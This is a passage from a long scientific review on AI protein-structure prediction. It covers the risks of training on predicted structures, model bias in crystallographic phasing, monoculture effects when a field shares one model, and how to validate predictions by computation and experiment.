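Other results are more favourable. *Predicting Structural Susceptibility of Proteins to Proteolytic Processing* describes a program that predicts where enzymes will cut a protein. The program improved when its developers added AlphaFold structures to the experimental ones. *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity* (2025) reports that one design model trained well on structures from the AlphaFold Database, while another produced much less varied designs after training on similar data. So the outcome depends on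 the model as well as the data.

A model trained on another model's predictions can even correct some of that model's errors. *Distillation of atomistic foundation models across architectures and chemical domains* (2025) describes small models that learned the forces between atoms from a larger model's output. Where the larger model overestimated a force, the small ones tended to predict lower values, closer to the reference calculation, probably because they smoothed over errors that followed no simple pattern. Training does pass on the regular geometry in Tan's study because it follows a pattern.

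Each of these tests covers a single step from one model to the next. They support mixing predictions with measurements and give good reason not to train on predictions alone, but they do not show what happens to a structure predictor after five or ten generations.

### A classifier trained on unreviewed labels

Annotation errors spread when databases copy from one another, and they can enter training data in the same way. *GAC-BiT-CNN* (Muazzam, Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that recognises methyltransferases, enzymes that attach a small carbon group to DNA, RNA, proteins and other molecules. Its training and test data came from an existing benchmark, whose creators had searched a public database for proteins with "methyltransferase" in their names. Swiss-Prot's curators had reviewed only 162 (5.7%) of the 2,862 positive examples used.

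Unreviewed labels can be correct, but the test could not show whether these were, because its labels came from the same search as the training labels. If annotation software had given a whole family the wrong name, the network would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct. The reported accuracy of 95.5% therefore partly measures agreement with the database. Muazzam and colleagues acknowledge that the network could partly reproduce the annotation software's errors.

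They also found other shortcuts. A single bacterial genome supplied 59% of the negative examples and none of the positive ones. A simple program given only each protein's length and amino acid composition reached 79.5% accuracy, perhaps in part by recognising that bacterium's proteins.

Better evidence comes from a test on 300 curated methyltransferases with known structures. The network found 89.4% of them. Eighty-seven of the 300 resembled a training sequence, but even if the network found all 87, it must also have found about 85% of the other 213, so it can recognise these enzymes even when they don't resemble its training sequences. There was no equally good test of false alarms, because all 300 negative examples in this set also appeared in the original benchmark.

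### Design tools scored by the predictor they were optimised against

Protein designers can generate thousands of candidate sequences in a day but make only a few in the laboratory. They commonly run each candidate through a structure predictor and keep those predicted with high confidence to fold into the intended shape. This is a sensible filter when the predictor wasn't used to create the candidates. With some design methods, however, researchers adjust the sequence or train the design model to raise the predictor's score, then report the same score as evidence of success.

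Optimising designs against a predictor can make its scores much less reliable. Suppose 10% of candidates would fold as intended, and the predictor accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Half of the accepted designs would then fold as intended. If optimisation finds sequences that the predictor wrongly scores highly, so that it accepts half of the bad candidates, only 17% of the accepted designs would fold as intended, although their scores would be just as high.

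*TheBioCollection* (2026) reports that structure predictors tend to give high pLDDT to repetitive sequences, such as the same two amino acids alternating along the chain. In its tests, an unadapted language model produced mostly sequences of this kind. AlphaFold 3 also often keeps predicting a protein's original fold after damaging mutations, so a design may pass its check despite faults that would stop the protein from folding.

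*AlphaFold distillation for inverse protein design* describes a faster substitute for AlphaFold that predicts AlphaFold's confidence directly from a sequence, so that designers can use it during training. Its developers state that where AlphaFold's scores are unreliable, the substitute's are too. Using AlphaFold to check designs made with the substitute would not expose such an error, even though the two programs are different.

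Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, cite several cases in which designs from AlphaFold-based methods looked well folded on the computer but failed in the laboratory. They give no failure rate. In their own experiments, they copied AlphaFold 3's internal description of a well-predicted protein into its calculations for unrelated, badly predicted proteins. The predicted distances between residues in those proteins then became much more certain. A designer who changes only the sequence cannot make this substitution, but the experiment shows that the model's certainty can rise without any new evidence about the protein. Designers can reduce the problem by scoring the final candidates with a predictor that had no role in the design, though two predictors trained on the PDB may share some weaknesses.

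### The phase problem and model bias

An experiment should break the circle, and usually it does. But crystallographers now often use a prediction to turn their measurements into a picture. They calculate the electron density at a point **x** in the crystal by adding up waves:

$$\rho(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{\mathbf{h}}|F_{\mathbf{h}}|\cos\left(2\pi\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{x}-\varphi_{\mathbf{h}}\right)$$

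*V* is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and each **h** labels one scattered ray. The ray's measured strength gives the amplitude |F|, but in molecular replacement the phase φ comes from the starting model, once the crystallographer has found where that model fits in the crystal.

The phases affect the map's appearance more than the amplitudes do. If the starting model has a loop in the wrong place, the map can show density there even though the crystal has none. This is called model bias, and it can make an error in the prediction look like experimental data.

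Model bias existed long before AlphaFold. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues, 2023) reports that crystallographers already used molecular replacement for about 80% of new structures. For the harder cases, they often obtained phases from an additional measurement, anomalous scattering, which uses the distinctive way certain atoms scatter X-rays. Those phases don't depend on a guess about the protein's shape. Predictions have largely removed the need for this extra measurement, and skipping it removes an independent check.

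Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), who edit crystallography journals, told their readers in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that using predictions as starting models had become standard practice. Rosignoli, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) report in *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* that one major software package can fetch a prediction from the AlphaFold Database and solve a structure without the user's intervention.

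### Free R, omit maps and rebuilding

Crystallographers use the R value to measure how well a model fits the data. It is the total difference between measured and calculated amplitudes, divided by the total measured amplitude. A perfect fit gives zero, and atoms placed at random give about 0.59. Since a program can lower R by fitting noise, researchers set aside some of the rays, usually 5% to 10%, and never adjust the model to fit them. The R value for this reserved set is called the free R. If a change to the model lowers R but not free R, the change probably fits noise.

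An omit map tests one part of a structure. The researcher deletes a doubtful loop, adjusts the remaining model so that it keeps no trace of the loop, and recalculates the map. If density for the loop returns, it comes from the measurements. If the region stays empty, the earlier density probably came from model bias.

The third safeguard is to rebuild the model against the data. Terwilliger and colleagues tested an automated version on 215 structures that other teams had solved with anomalous scattering, but without using the anomalous data. Their program removed the parts of each prediction with pLDDT below 70, placed the rest in the crystal, and adjusted it to the map. It then fed the rebuilt structure to AlphaFold as a template and repeated the cycle at least three times. It kept a rebuilt model only if free R had fallen.

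The program found a position for the prediction in 208 cases, which Kovalevskiy and colleagues count as successes. But only 187 of the resulting maps matched the deposited structures well enough to meet the team's threshold. The other 21 maps were mostly wrong. Free R helped identify the failures. Its median was 0.30 in the successful cases, while most of the failures had a free R above 0.5, a poor placement score, or both.

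Free R is much less useful for detecting small errors, because it is a single number for the whole crystal. Six misplaced residues in a protein of 300 affect only 2% of the atoms. Ordinary checks of bond geometry may also miss a wrong loop taken from AlphaFold. In Terwilliger's comparison, only 0.3% of side chains in the predictions had unusual shapes, compared with 2% in the deposited structures, so the predictions looked better by that standard. But the predictions had far more atoms that were too close together, which is a more useful warning sign.

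The last step of the cycle can also mislead, because AlphaFold tends to preserve the shape of a good template, down to the side chains. If a researcher gives it a rebuilt structure as a template and gets the same structure back, the agreement adds little to the evidence from the map.

### When the data can correct a wrong start

In one of Terwilliger's cases, the data reached a resolution of 1.45 ångströms, fine enough to show most atoms separately. The initial prediction was off by 2.9 ångströms overall, with one domain in the wrong orientation. The first map was clear where the prediction was right but blurred where it was wrong, and the blurred parts did not follow the model. After one round of rebuilding, the error fell to 0.1 ångströms, with 90% of the residues in place.

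Coarser data are less likely to reveal errors in a model, because the number of measurable rays is inversely proportional to the cube of the resolution. In a typical protein crystal, which is about half water, there are about 23 measured rays per atom at 1.45 ångströms, four at 2.6 and fewer than two at 3.5. Each atom usually needs four numbers, three for its position and one for how much it moves. At resolutions coarser than about 2.6 ångströms, the measurements alone can't determine all of these numbers, so programs fill the gap with standard bond lengths and angles. These rule out impossible shapes but don't determine which of two reasonable loops is in the crystal.

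There is no exact resolution cut-off for detecting errors. A misplaced domain can be visible at 3.5 ångströms, while a wrong side chain may go unnoticed at 2.5 if that part of the crystal is disordered. As a rough guide, researchers can usually correct a wrong loop with data better than 2 ångströms if they look for the error, but they often cannot determine side-chain positions with data worse than 3. Terwilliger's structures ranged from 1.0 to 4.6 ångströms, and free R depended only slightly on resolution, so a good free R at 4 ångströms does not mean that the details are as reliable as at 1.5.

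Electron microscopy avoids part of the problem, since the images contain the phases and building the atomic model normally doesn't change the map. But many maps are too coarse to show individual atoms, so researchers fill in the detail with predictions. Rosignoli and colleagues describe how a team used AlphaFold's structures to supply atomic detail and bridge gaps in the data for part of the nuclear pore complex, the large gateway between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. This use was reasonable, but a reader who takes every atom in such a model as measured relies too much on the prediction.

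There is only indirect evidence on whether predicted features remain by accident. In Terwilliger's test, 2% of side chains in the rebuilt models were unusual, the same share as in the deposited structures and well above AlphaFold's 0.3%. Rebuilding therefore seems to have removed most of the prediction's excessive regularity, although some of the unusual side chains may be rebuilding errors. The test cannot show how often errors remain in newer entries, because it used structures whose original phases did not depend on AlphaFold. Many newer structures have no such independent phases for comparison. They also enter the PDB as experimental structures, so any remaining prediction errors can become training data for the next model.

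## What happens when a whole field uses the same model

If ten laboratories study a protein with ten unrelated methods, a mistake in one method will usually show up as a disagreement. In a monoculture, where many researchers use the same model or method, they make the same errors, so no disagreement reveals them. A monoculture can also narrow research, because people with the same tool tend to choose the problems it handles well. These effects need separate evidence, because a field could share one model's errors while studying a wide range of questions, or crowd into a few topics with a model that is nearly always right.

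### How much another model adds

Suppose *k* models estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/*k*. The number of independent models that would do as well as the *k* correlated ones is therefore

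$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

| Correlation between errors | Three models | Ten models | Any number of models |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | at most 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | at most 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | at most 1.25 |

Averaging ten models whose errors correlate at 0.6 reduces error variance as much as averaging about 1.6 independent models. An eleventh such model would raise that figure by only 0.01, whereas one independent method of equal accuracy would raise it by 1.0. An independent method with twice the error variance would still raise it by 0.5, if the researcher gives it less weight. This calculation leaves out any bias that all the models share. If every model puts a loop 3 ångströms too far to one side, so does their average.

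Chemists usually check whether two models agree on a ligand's position instead of averaging their predictions, but correlated errors affect this check too. Suppose each model is wrong about 30% of complexes. If their errors are independent, then when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 30% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 72%. Agreement is then weaker evidence that the position is right than it would be with independent errors, though disagreement is still a useful warning because two wrong models may predict different positions.

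AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix probably have correlated errors. All four learned mainly from the PDB, with the same cut-off date, and the last three largely follow AlphaFold 3's published design. All four did worse on complexes unlike their training data, and AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 made similar errors in the tests with ruined binding sites.

These results are not enough to calculate *r*, which requires counting how often the models are wrong about the same complexes. The Mac1 study sets an upper limit for one pair. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly and Boltz-2 placed 53%, so even if Boltz-2 failed on every ligand that AlphaFold 3 got wrong, the correlation would be only about 0.7, and the true value could be much lower. Porta-Pardo and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that RoseTTAFold tends to predict the same structure as AlphaFold where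 AlphaFold's pLDDT is high. But accurate models also agree when both are right, so this finding does little to show whether they share errors.

To measure how similar language models' errors are, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which suggests a shared fault. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This is weaker evidence, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Two forecasters whose guesses scattered independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors that correlate at 0.86 on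 questions where half the answers are yes. The correlation Spiro found could therefore come from shared faults, unpredictable events or both.

### A more accurate shared model can lower the total

A shared model can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. The argument also applies to laboratories choosing which molecules to develop, as long as two laboratories gain little from developing the same one.

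An example using the Mallows model, one of their ranking models, shows how the loss arises. Three molecules are worth 2, 1 and 0. A laboratory's own ranking puts the best molecule first 57% of the time, and the shared model does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value a laboratory obtains.

| This laboratory uses | The other uses its own ranking | The other uses the shared model |
|---|---:|---:|
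| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The shared model | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each laboratory gains by using the shared model, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their own rankings. If the shared model wrongly ranks a good molecule last, neither laboratory will choose it, whereas with separate rankings either one might.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the private rankings are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in each is on average better than its own second choice. This gives whoever chooses second a reason to prefer a fresh ranking to the next name on the list the first chooser used. The second condition is that whoever chooses second does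 better when the first chooser had a less accurate ranking, because better candidates remain.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the private rankings. A firm whose competitor uses the algorithm then prefers its own ranking. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, the condition on weaker competitors implies that the firm would be better off if its competitor went back to a private ranking, so both firms would do better with private rankings than with the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves slightly, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but they still do worse than they would with private rankings.

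The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, where rankings closer to the true order are more likely. They also hold for three candidates whose scores contain Gaussian or Laplacian noise, two common patterns of error. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard one, sharing makes no difference. With Laplacian noise and 15 candidates, sharing can help.

The known losses are mostly small. Kleinberg and Raghavan report about 4% in one example with two firms and about 0.2% in another with three. The loss occurs only when the shared algorithm is slightly better than the alternatives. In the example above, it disappears once the model ranks the best molecule first about 61% of the time. AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of its rivals, so this effect is a poor reason to avoid using it to predict folds. The effect matters more for tasks on which a shared model barely beats the methods laboratories already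 had.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the total value at an equilibrium is always at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and any number of rankings, shared or private. At an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its ranking alone. The argument has two cases. If earlier firms have taken candidates worth at least half of the best total, the equilibrium includes that value. If not, enough good candidates remain that firms could collectively secure half by switching to the rankings they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, together they must already be getting at least that much.

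This limit applies only if no candidate has a negative value and each ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the others are placed. Random errors usually meet the second condition, but systematic ones may not. For example, AlphaFold consistently predicts the wrong fold for the isolated end of RfaH. If a model's errors consistently favour the wrong candidate, the loss can exceed half, with no upper limit if the errors are severe enough. Values can also be negative in practice, since developing a useless molecule costs money.

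### Monocultures of knowing and of knowers

In the hiring model, the list of candidates is fixed, but a shared tool can also influence which questions researchers consider. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that, as a result, scientists could produce more while understanding less. They describe two kinds of monoculture.

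In a monoculture of knowing, one way of asking questions and judging answers crowds out the others. AI tools favour questions with a measurable target and plenty of data, so researchers who want to be productive have a reason to choose those questions. In a monoculture of knowers, one standpoint and its assumptions dominate. A standpoint is the perspective people gain from their training, experience and position in society. Messeri and Crockett think the idea of AI as an objective observer encourages a monoculture of knowers, because it makes the people behind a model's data and design easy to forget. In an interview with Scientific American, they add that a group with many kinds of minds is more likely to spot false assumptions.

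They also describe three illusions that can keep researchers from noticing the loss. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand something better than they do. Someone with an accurate predicted structure may think they know why the protein folds that way, although the prediction doesn't explain it. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers think they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit their tools. A search through 200 million structures in most cases covers only one shape per protein and misses the second fold of a fold switcher, even though the search seems exhaustive. In the illusion of objectivity, researchers assume a tool has no standpoint. AlphaFold's training data, however, reflect which proteins researchers thought worth measuring and were able to crystallise over decades.

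Messeri and Crockett make this argument about AI in science generally, and the protein examples are applications of it. They identify the risk through conceptual analysis and do not measure how common it is. They also argue that better models will not remove the risk, because it comes from how much researchers trust a tool and which questions they then neglect. A more accurate AlphaFold could strengthen the illusion of breadth by giving researchers fewer reasons to look elsewhere.

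### AI use and the range of topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, is the largest attempt to measure such narrowing. The researchers collected 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify each paper as using AI or not, based on its title and abstract. Compared with human experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

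Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Among junior scientists who went on to lead a project, those who used AI did so 1.37 years sooner.

The researchers measured the range of topics with a program that places each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on related subjects lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

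They also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. Such citations were 22% less common when the earlier work used AI. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work near a popular topic without building on each other's results. The papers citing any one AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range than those citing a comparable non-AI paper. The narrowing therefore seems to come from many researchers starting in the same places, not from AI papers leading to narrower follow-up work. Of the explanations the team examined, only the amount of available data mattered much. AI research gathers where data are plentiful, and a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

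Hao and colleagues state that they cannot fully establish cause. Productive scientists with good data may be quicker to adopt AI, and although the advantage remained when people with similar early careers were compared, that comparison cannot rule out every difference between them. In the abstract, Hao and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied. They base this on a comparison of AI papers, which are fewer than one in a hundred, with other papers. Adding a narrow group of papers reduces the range of the whole literature only if it draws people away from other topics, which this comparison does not test.

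The study also only partly covers monoculture in the sense of a shared model, because its AI papers used many methods, some of them decades old. A biologist who looked up an AlphaFold structure but did not mention it in the abstract would count as a non-user.

### Which proteins researchers chose after AlphaFold

AlphaFold allows a closer test, because its predictions appeared suddenly and were more useful for some proteins than for others. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) followed about 530,000 proteins from 2017 to 2025. For each, they calculated the share of residues that AlphaFold 2 predicted with a pLDDT of at least 70. They tested whether laboratories deposited more experimental structures after 2021 for proteins with a higher share, controlling for factors such as size, disease links and earlier research.

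Proteins that AlphaFold confidently predicted in full gained 41% more deposits than proteins with no usable prediction. Among proteins that already had a measured structure before 2017, the difference was 64%. Both figures compare extremes, since AlphaFold confidently predicts 87% of the average protein. Between the top and bottom quarters of proteins, ranked by the share confidently predicted, the corresponding differences were 14% and 21%.

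First structures of previously unmeasured proteins did not increase after AlphaFold's release. Mohnen and Gans estimated a 31% fall, but they also found a significant decline when they repeated the analysis as if AlphaFold had appeared in 2016, so part of the fall had probably begun earlier. A larger share of the remaining first structures were of close relatives of proteins that laboratories had already measured. Structures showing a new shape of a known protein, or a known protein with a ligand, became more common, while those with an entirely new fold became rarer.

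AlphaFold seems to have encouraged experiments that add detail to known proteins more than experiments on unfamiliar ones. The added detail is valuable because structure predictors do badly on alternative shapes, and future models can be trained on the new examples. But if fewer new folds enter the PDB, later models will have less data on the least familiar proteins. A laboratory that measures such a protein pays the full cost of the experiment, while others get most of the benefit from any improvement in later models.

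Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, reach a more favourable conclusion by excluding papers that report structures and counting those on matters such as a protein's function or its role in disease. After 2021, research on proteins that had no measured structure before AlphaFold grew 15% to 40% more than research on those that had one. New papers on the proteins without a measured structure were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold. Hill and Stein compare the effect to a floodlight that makes neglected proteins easier to study. They found no similar shift in early drug research, though those results are noisy.

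The findings are compatible because a predicted structure lets a biologist start work on an obscure protein but also makes it less urgent to determine that protein's structure experimentally. The same tool can therefore widen research on what proteins do while narrowing the set of proteins that laboratories measure for the first time. The evidence on experimental choices is less settled. Hill and Stein found that the average AlphaFold confidence for newly measured proteins barely changed. They also cite Qian's finding that structural biologists moved away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes, which is hard to reconcile with the increase that Mohnen and Gans report.

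### A simulated research community

Data on real scientists cannot easily show what would have happened if everyone had used a different kind of tool. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) explored this by simulating 100 researchers (or research teams). Each has a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In a drug project, these might include which molecular features to screen for, which animal to test in and how to organise a clinical trial. An AI tool can advise on only ten of the 20 decisions.

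In the main version of the simulation, the value of each decision depends on its own setting and on nine other decisions, so changing one can improve or spoil a strategy. The simulation varies how many of these links cross between the ten AI decisions and the other ten. At a modularity of 0.8, eight of the ten influences on a decision's value come from its own half, and at 1.0 the halves are separate.

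In each round, a researcher has a 10% chance of copying the whole strategy of their most successful contact. Otherwise, the researcher either asks the AI tool or changes one decision at random within their own expertise. They keep a change only if it improves their result. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities that had no AI. They measured average success once everyone had settled on a strategy. To measure diversity, they counted the decisions on which pairs of researchers differed and added up the counts over the run.

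The simplest tool gives everyone the same advice, which is to copy the ten AI decisions of whoever is currently doing best. The researchers also tested two remedies. A randomised tool copies the ten decisions of a randomly chosen member of the top tenth of the community. A personalised tool finds, for each researcher, the one change among the ten AI decisions that would most improve their strategy.

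| Advice | Success when the halves are closely linked | Success when the halves are largely separate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Little or no gain, harm with heavy use | Gains, mainly with light to moderate use | Down 25% on average |
| Randomised | Little or no gain, harm with heavy use | Gains that last even with heavy use | Lower in all settings |
| Personalised | Substantial gains | Gains, but smaller when fully separate | Level or slightly higher with light use |

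Uniform advice reduced diversity even where it helped, so a loss of diversity is not harmful in itself. When the halves were separate, the community was often converging on a good answer. When they were closely linked, the advice often did not suit the researcher's other decisions, so asking for it wasted a round. Uniform advice also produced early gains, but these later disappeared in some communities, most often when each researcher could explore 15 of the 20 decisions alone. Those communities had more to lose by settling early, whereas communities whose members could explore only five kept a small benefit.

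Randomising the advice addresses early convergence but not the problem of advice that doesn't fit. Personalising it addresses both, although the randomised tool did slightly better when the halves were fully separate. In that case, the personalised tool tended to lead people to the nearest good solution and leave them stuck there. A version that could recommend two changes at once did better, as did communities whose members spent more of their own effort on the decisions that AI could not handle.

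The personalised tool has an unrealistic advantage because it has access to every decision a researcher has made and the exact effect of each possible change. Fazelpour and colleagues tested how much this matters with two other versions. One sometimes recommended a random change, and it did slightly worse but showed the same pattern. The other could only copy ten decisions from an existing researcher, as the uniform tool does, but picked the set that best suited the person asking. It did much better than the uniform tool, so fitting the advice to the person accounts for much of the gain. Even this version relied on advance information about how each combination would perform.

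Other simplifications probably make the simulation underestimate the harm from bad advice. The simulated researchers recognise a poor recommendation at once and lose only one round, whereas real researchers may follow a wrong prediction for months. Everyone in the simulation also has the same access to AI, and nobody gains by publishing first.

The uniform tool is a poor model of AlphaFold. It can only pass on decisions that someone in the community has already made, while AlphaFold provides structures that nobody had. The simulation is a better model of shared routines, such as keeping only complexes with an ipTM above 0.8. That cut-off may work for the team that made it popular but fail for another team with different proteins, because its success depends on decisions made outside the software.

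### The case for a common tool

Standardisation has advantages that these models mostly leave out. When two groups predict their proteins with the same version of AlphaFold, a difference between the structures is more likely to reflect the proteins than the software. A single careful test of a shared model also benefits everyone who uses it. Terwilliger's comparison with experimental maps produced error rates that apply fairly directly to millions of AlphaFold Database entries. If every laboratory had written its own program, each program would need a similar study, and most would never get one.

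Fazelpour and colleagues argue that scientific problems rarely divide naturally into separate parts, and that researchers make them separable through shared protocols and a division of labour. For example, a standard file format and confidence score let one group use a structure that another predicted without knowing how the other group works. Some standardisation may therefore be necessary before uniform advice can help.

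A free common tool also lets more people take part. An experimental structure can cost $100,000 to $300,000, according to Mohnen and Gans, and the most active tenth of laboratories produced 71% of the deposits they studied. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that AlphaFold benefits researchers at lower-ranked universities, measured by their share of publications in top journals. But Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and the citation gap between them and less-cited colleagues widened. Both findings can be true, since a tool may help newcomers enter a field while its leading laboratories increase their lead.

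*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay on science run largely by AI, lists wider access among the benefits of such systems. The drawbacks it lists include more uniform approaches, ownership by a few organisations and the risk that wealthy institutions benefit first. Researchers who depend on a common tool also depend on its owner's decisions about access and updates.

Most of the advantages of a common tool come from shared data, formats and tests, which several different models could use. One dominant model is easiest to justify when it is far more accurate than the alternatives, as AlphaFold 2 was for protein folds. The case is much weaker for deciding which molecules bind to a protein, because Boltz-2 and conventional docking did this about equally well in the tests on three drug targets. If laboratories all used Boltz-2 to select molecules, they would gain little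 accuracy over docking and would all miss the binders it ranked too low.

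## How scientists check a prediction before relying on it

Validation means checking a prediction against evidence that does not come from the model itself. Agreement between models that learned from the same archive is a weak reason to trust a prediction, because the models can share errors. In structural biology, validation usually requires an experiment, which can take months, so researchers start with quicker checks on a computer. These can expose a bad prediction, but a prediction that passes them all may still be wrong.

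### Checks on the computer

The right checks depend on what the prediction is for, so a researcher should begin by writing down the intended use and the accuracy it needs. Drug design needs especially high accuracy. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) note that computational chemists usually accept a predicted ligand position within 2.5 ångströms of the measured one. They think a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want it within 1 ångström. In the blind test they describe, AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström, so it met the stricter standard only about half the time.

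The researcher then checks the confidence scores for the region that matters, since a structure with a high average score can still have a poorly predicted binding site. Agarwal and McShan (2024), in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction beyond rigid globular proteins*, advise against drawing biological conclusions from regions with a pLDDT below 70 or a PAE above 5 ångströms. Users can often spot a wrongly folded region or a misplaced whole domain from such scores, but not errors in a high-confidence region or side chains that point the wrong way on a correct backbone.

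Scientists can also easily look up a good prediction for the wrong molecule. The protein in the experiment may be shortened, carry a mutation, or come from a different variant of the gene than the database sequence. The AlphaFold Database leaves out very long proteins. Rosignoli and colleagues give the limit as 2,700 residues, or 1,280 for sequences that no curator has reviewed. The model version and settings can change the prediction too.

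Missing binding partners are harder to spot. AlphaFold 2 leaves out metals, cofactors and ligands, but it learned from proteins both with and without them. Agarwal and McShan point out that users cannot tell from its scores which form a prediction resembles. They suggest this is why AlphaFold's model of polycystin 2 differs from the measured structure with calcium bound. For a complex, the user must also know how many copies of each chain it contains. When the organisers of the 2024 CASP contest withheld this number, many groups worked it out for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes.

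Software can test the geometry by looking for overlapping atoms, impossible bond angles and molecules with the wrong handedness. Some faults show up only when the predicted structure is compared with the protein's natural surroundings. The oily core of a cell membrane is about 30 ångströms thick, and a helix rises 1.5 ångströms per residue, so a straight helix needs about 20 residues to cross it. Agarwal and McShan cite a benchmark in which some models had very high pLDDT although their membrane-spanning parts did not match the thickness of any natural membrane.

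Researchers can test what a prediction depends on by rerunning the model with a different random seed, fewer sequences in the alignment, or binding partners added or removed. A particularly useful control is to ruin the binding site on purpose, as Masters and colleagues did. If the model still puts the ligand there, the predicted contacts are poor evidence that the ligand binds.

Scientists often need to run a model more than once to check a prediction. EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3's predictions been validated?* describes a comparison on immune receptors that gave AlphaFold 3 five attempts from a single seed and a specialised competitor 1,000 attempts, although AlphaFold 3 needs many seeds for such proteins. The same page describes ABCFold, a program that runs AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 from one input file, which makes differences between their predictions easier to find. But rerunning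 a model cannot expose a consistent bias. For example, AlphaFold 3 tends to predict the active form of G protein-coupled receptors, a large family of drug targets, even when the ligand blocks them.

Physical simulation can test a predicted structure against physics that the model may not capture. A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step, usually about two femtoseconds, and repeats. A badly placed ligand may drift out of its pocket, or a buried charge may pull the core of the protein apart. But simulating one microsecond takes about 500 million steps, and many proteins change shape more slowly than that, so staying intact in a short simulation is only weak evidence that a structure is correct. Simulations can also make correct binding look unstable. When Masters and colleagues simulated normal CDK2 with ATP, the enzyme's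 natural partner, the ATP was unbound for much of the time.

### What each experiment can refute

An experiment tests a prediction only if some possible result would count against it. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe such a test for midnolin, a protein that helps the cell destroy other proteins. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted that midnolin binds a short strand in each of its targets. The researchers mutated or deleted this strand in several targets, and midnolin stopped binding them. Continued binding would have been strong evidence against the prediction.

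The result supports the predicted binding but does not prove every detail, because deleting a strand can disturb the rest of a protein. Researchers can reduce this doubt by checking that the altered protein still folds. They can also test two residues that are predicted to attract each other through opposite charges. If reversing the charge on one residue stops the binding, and then reversing the charge on the other restores it, the two residues are very probably in contact.

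| Experiment | What it measures | Result that counts against the prediction | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | Effect of replacing chosen residues | Binding survives a drastic change at the predicted contact | Binding may stop because the mutant misfolds |
| Cross-linking | Which residues a short chemical tether can join | A link between residues far apart in the model | A missing link means little |
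| Small-angle X-ray scattering | Overall size and shape in solution | Scattering differs from that calculated for the model | Different shapes can scatter alike |
| Cryo-electron microscopy | A three-dimensional map of frozen molecules | A domain or chain does not fit the map | Coarse maps do not show side chains |
| X-ray crystallography | Electron density in a crystal | Clear density contradicts a loop, side chain or ligand position | The crystal may favour one shape |

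Common cross-linking chemicals join residues whose alpha carbons are up to about 30 ångströms apart. If a link joins residues that the predicted structure places 60 ångströms apart, then the prediction is wrong, the protein moves, or the link joined two copies of the protein.

Small-angle scattering is well suited to testing how domains are arranged. Its simplest result is the radius of gyration, the root-mean-square distance of a protein's mass from its centre. For two identical domains, each with radius of gyration *r*, whose centres lie a distance *d* apart, it is

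$$R_g=\sqrt{r^2+(d/2)^2}$$

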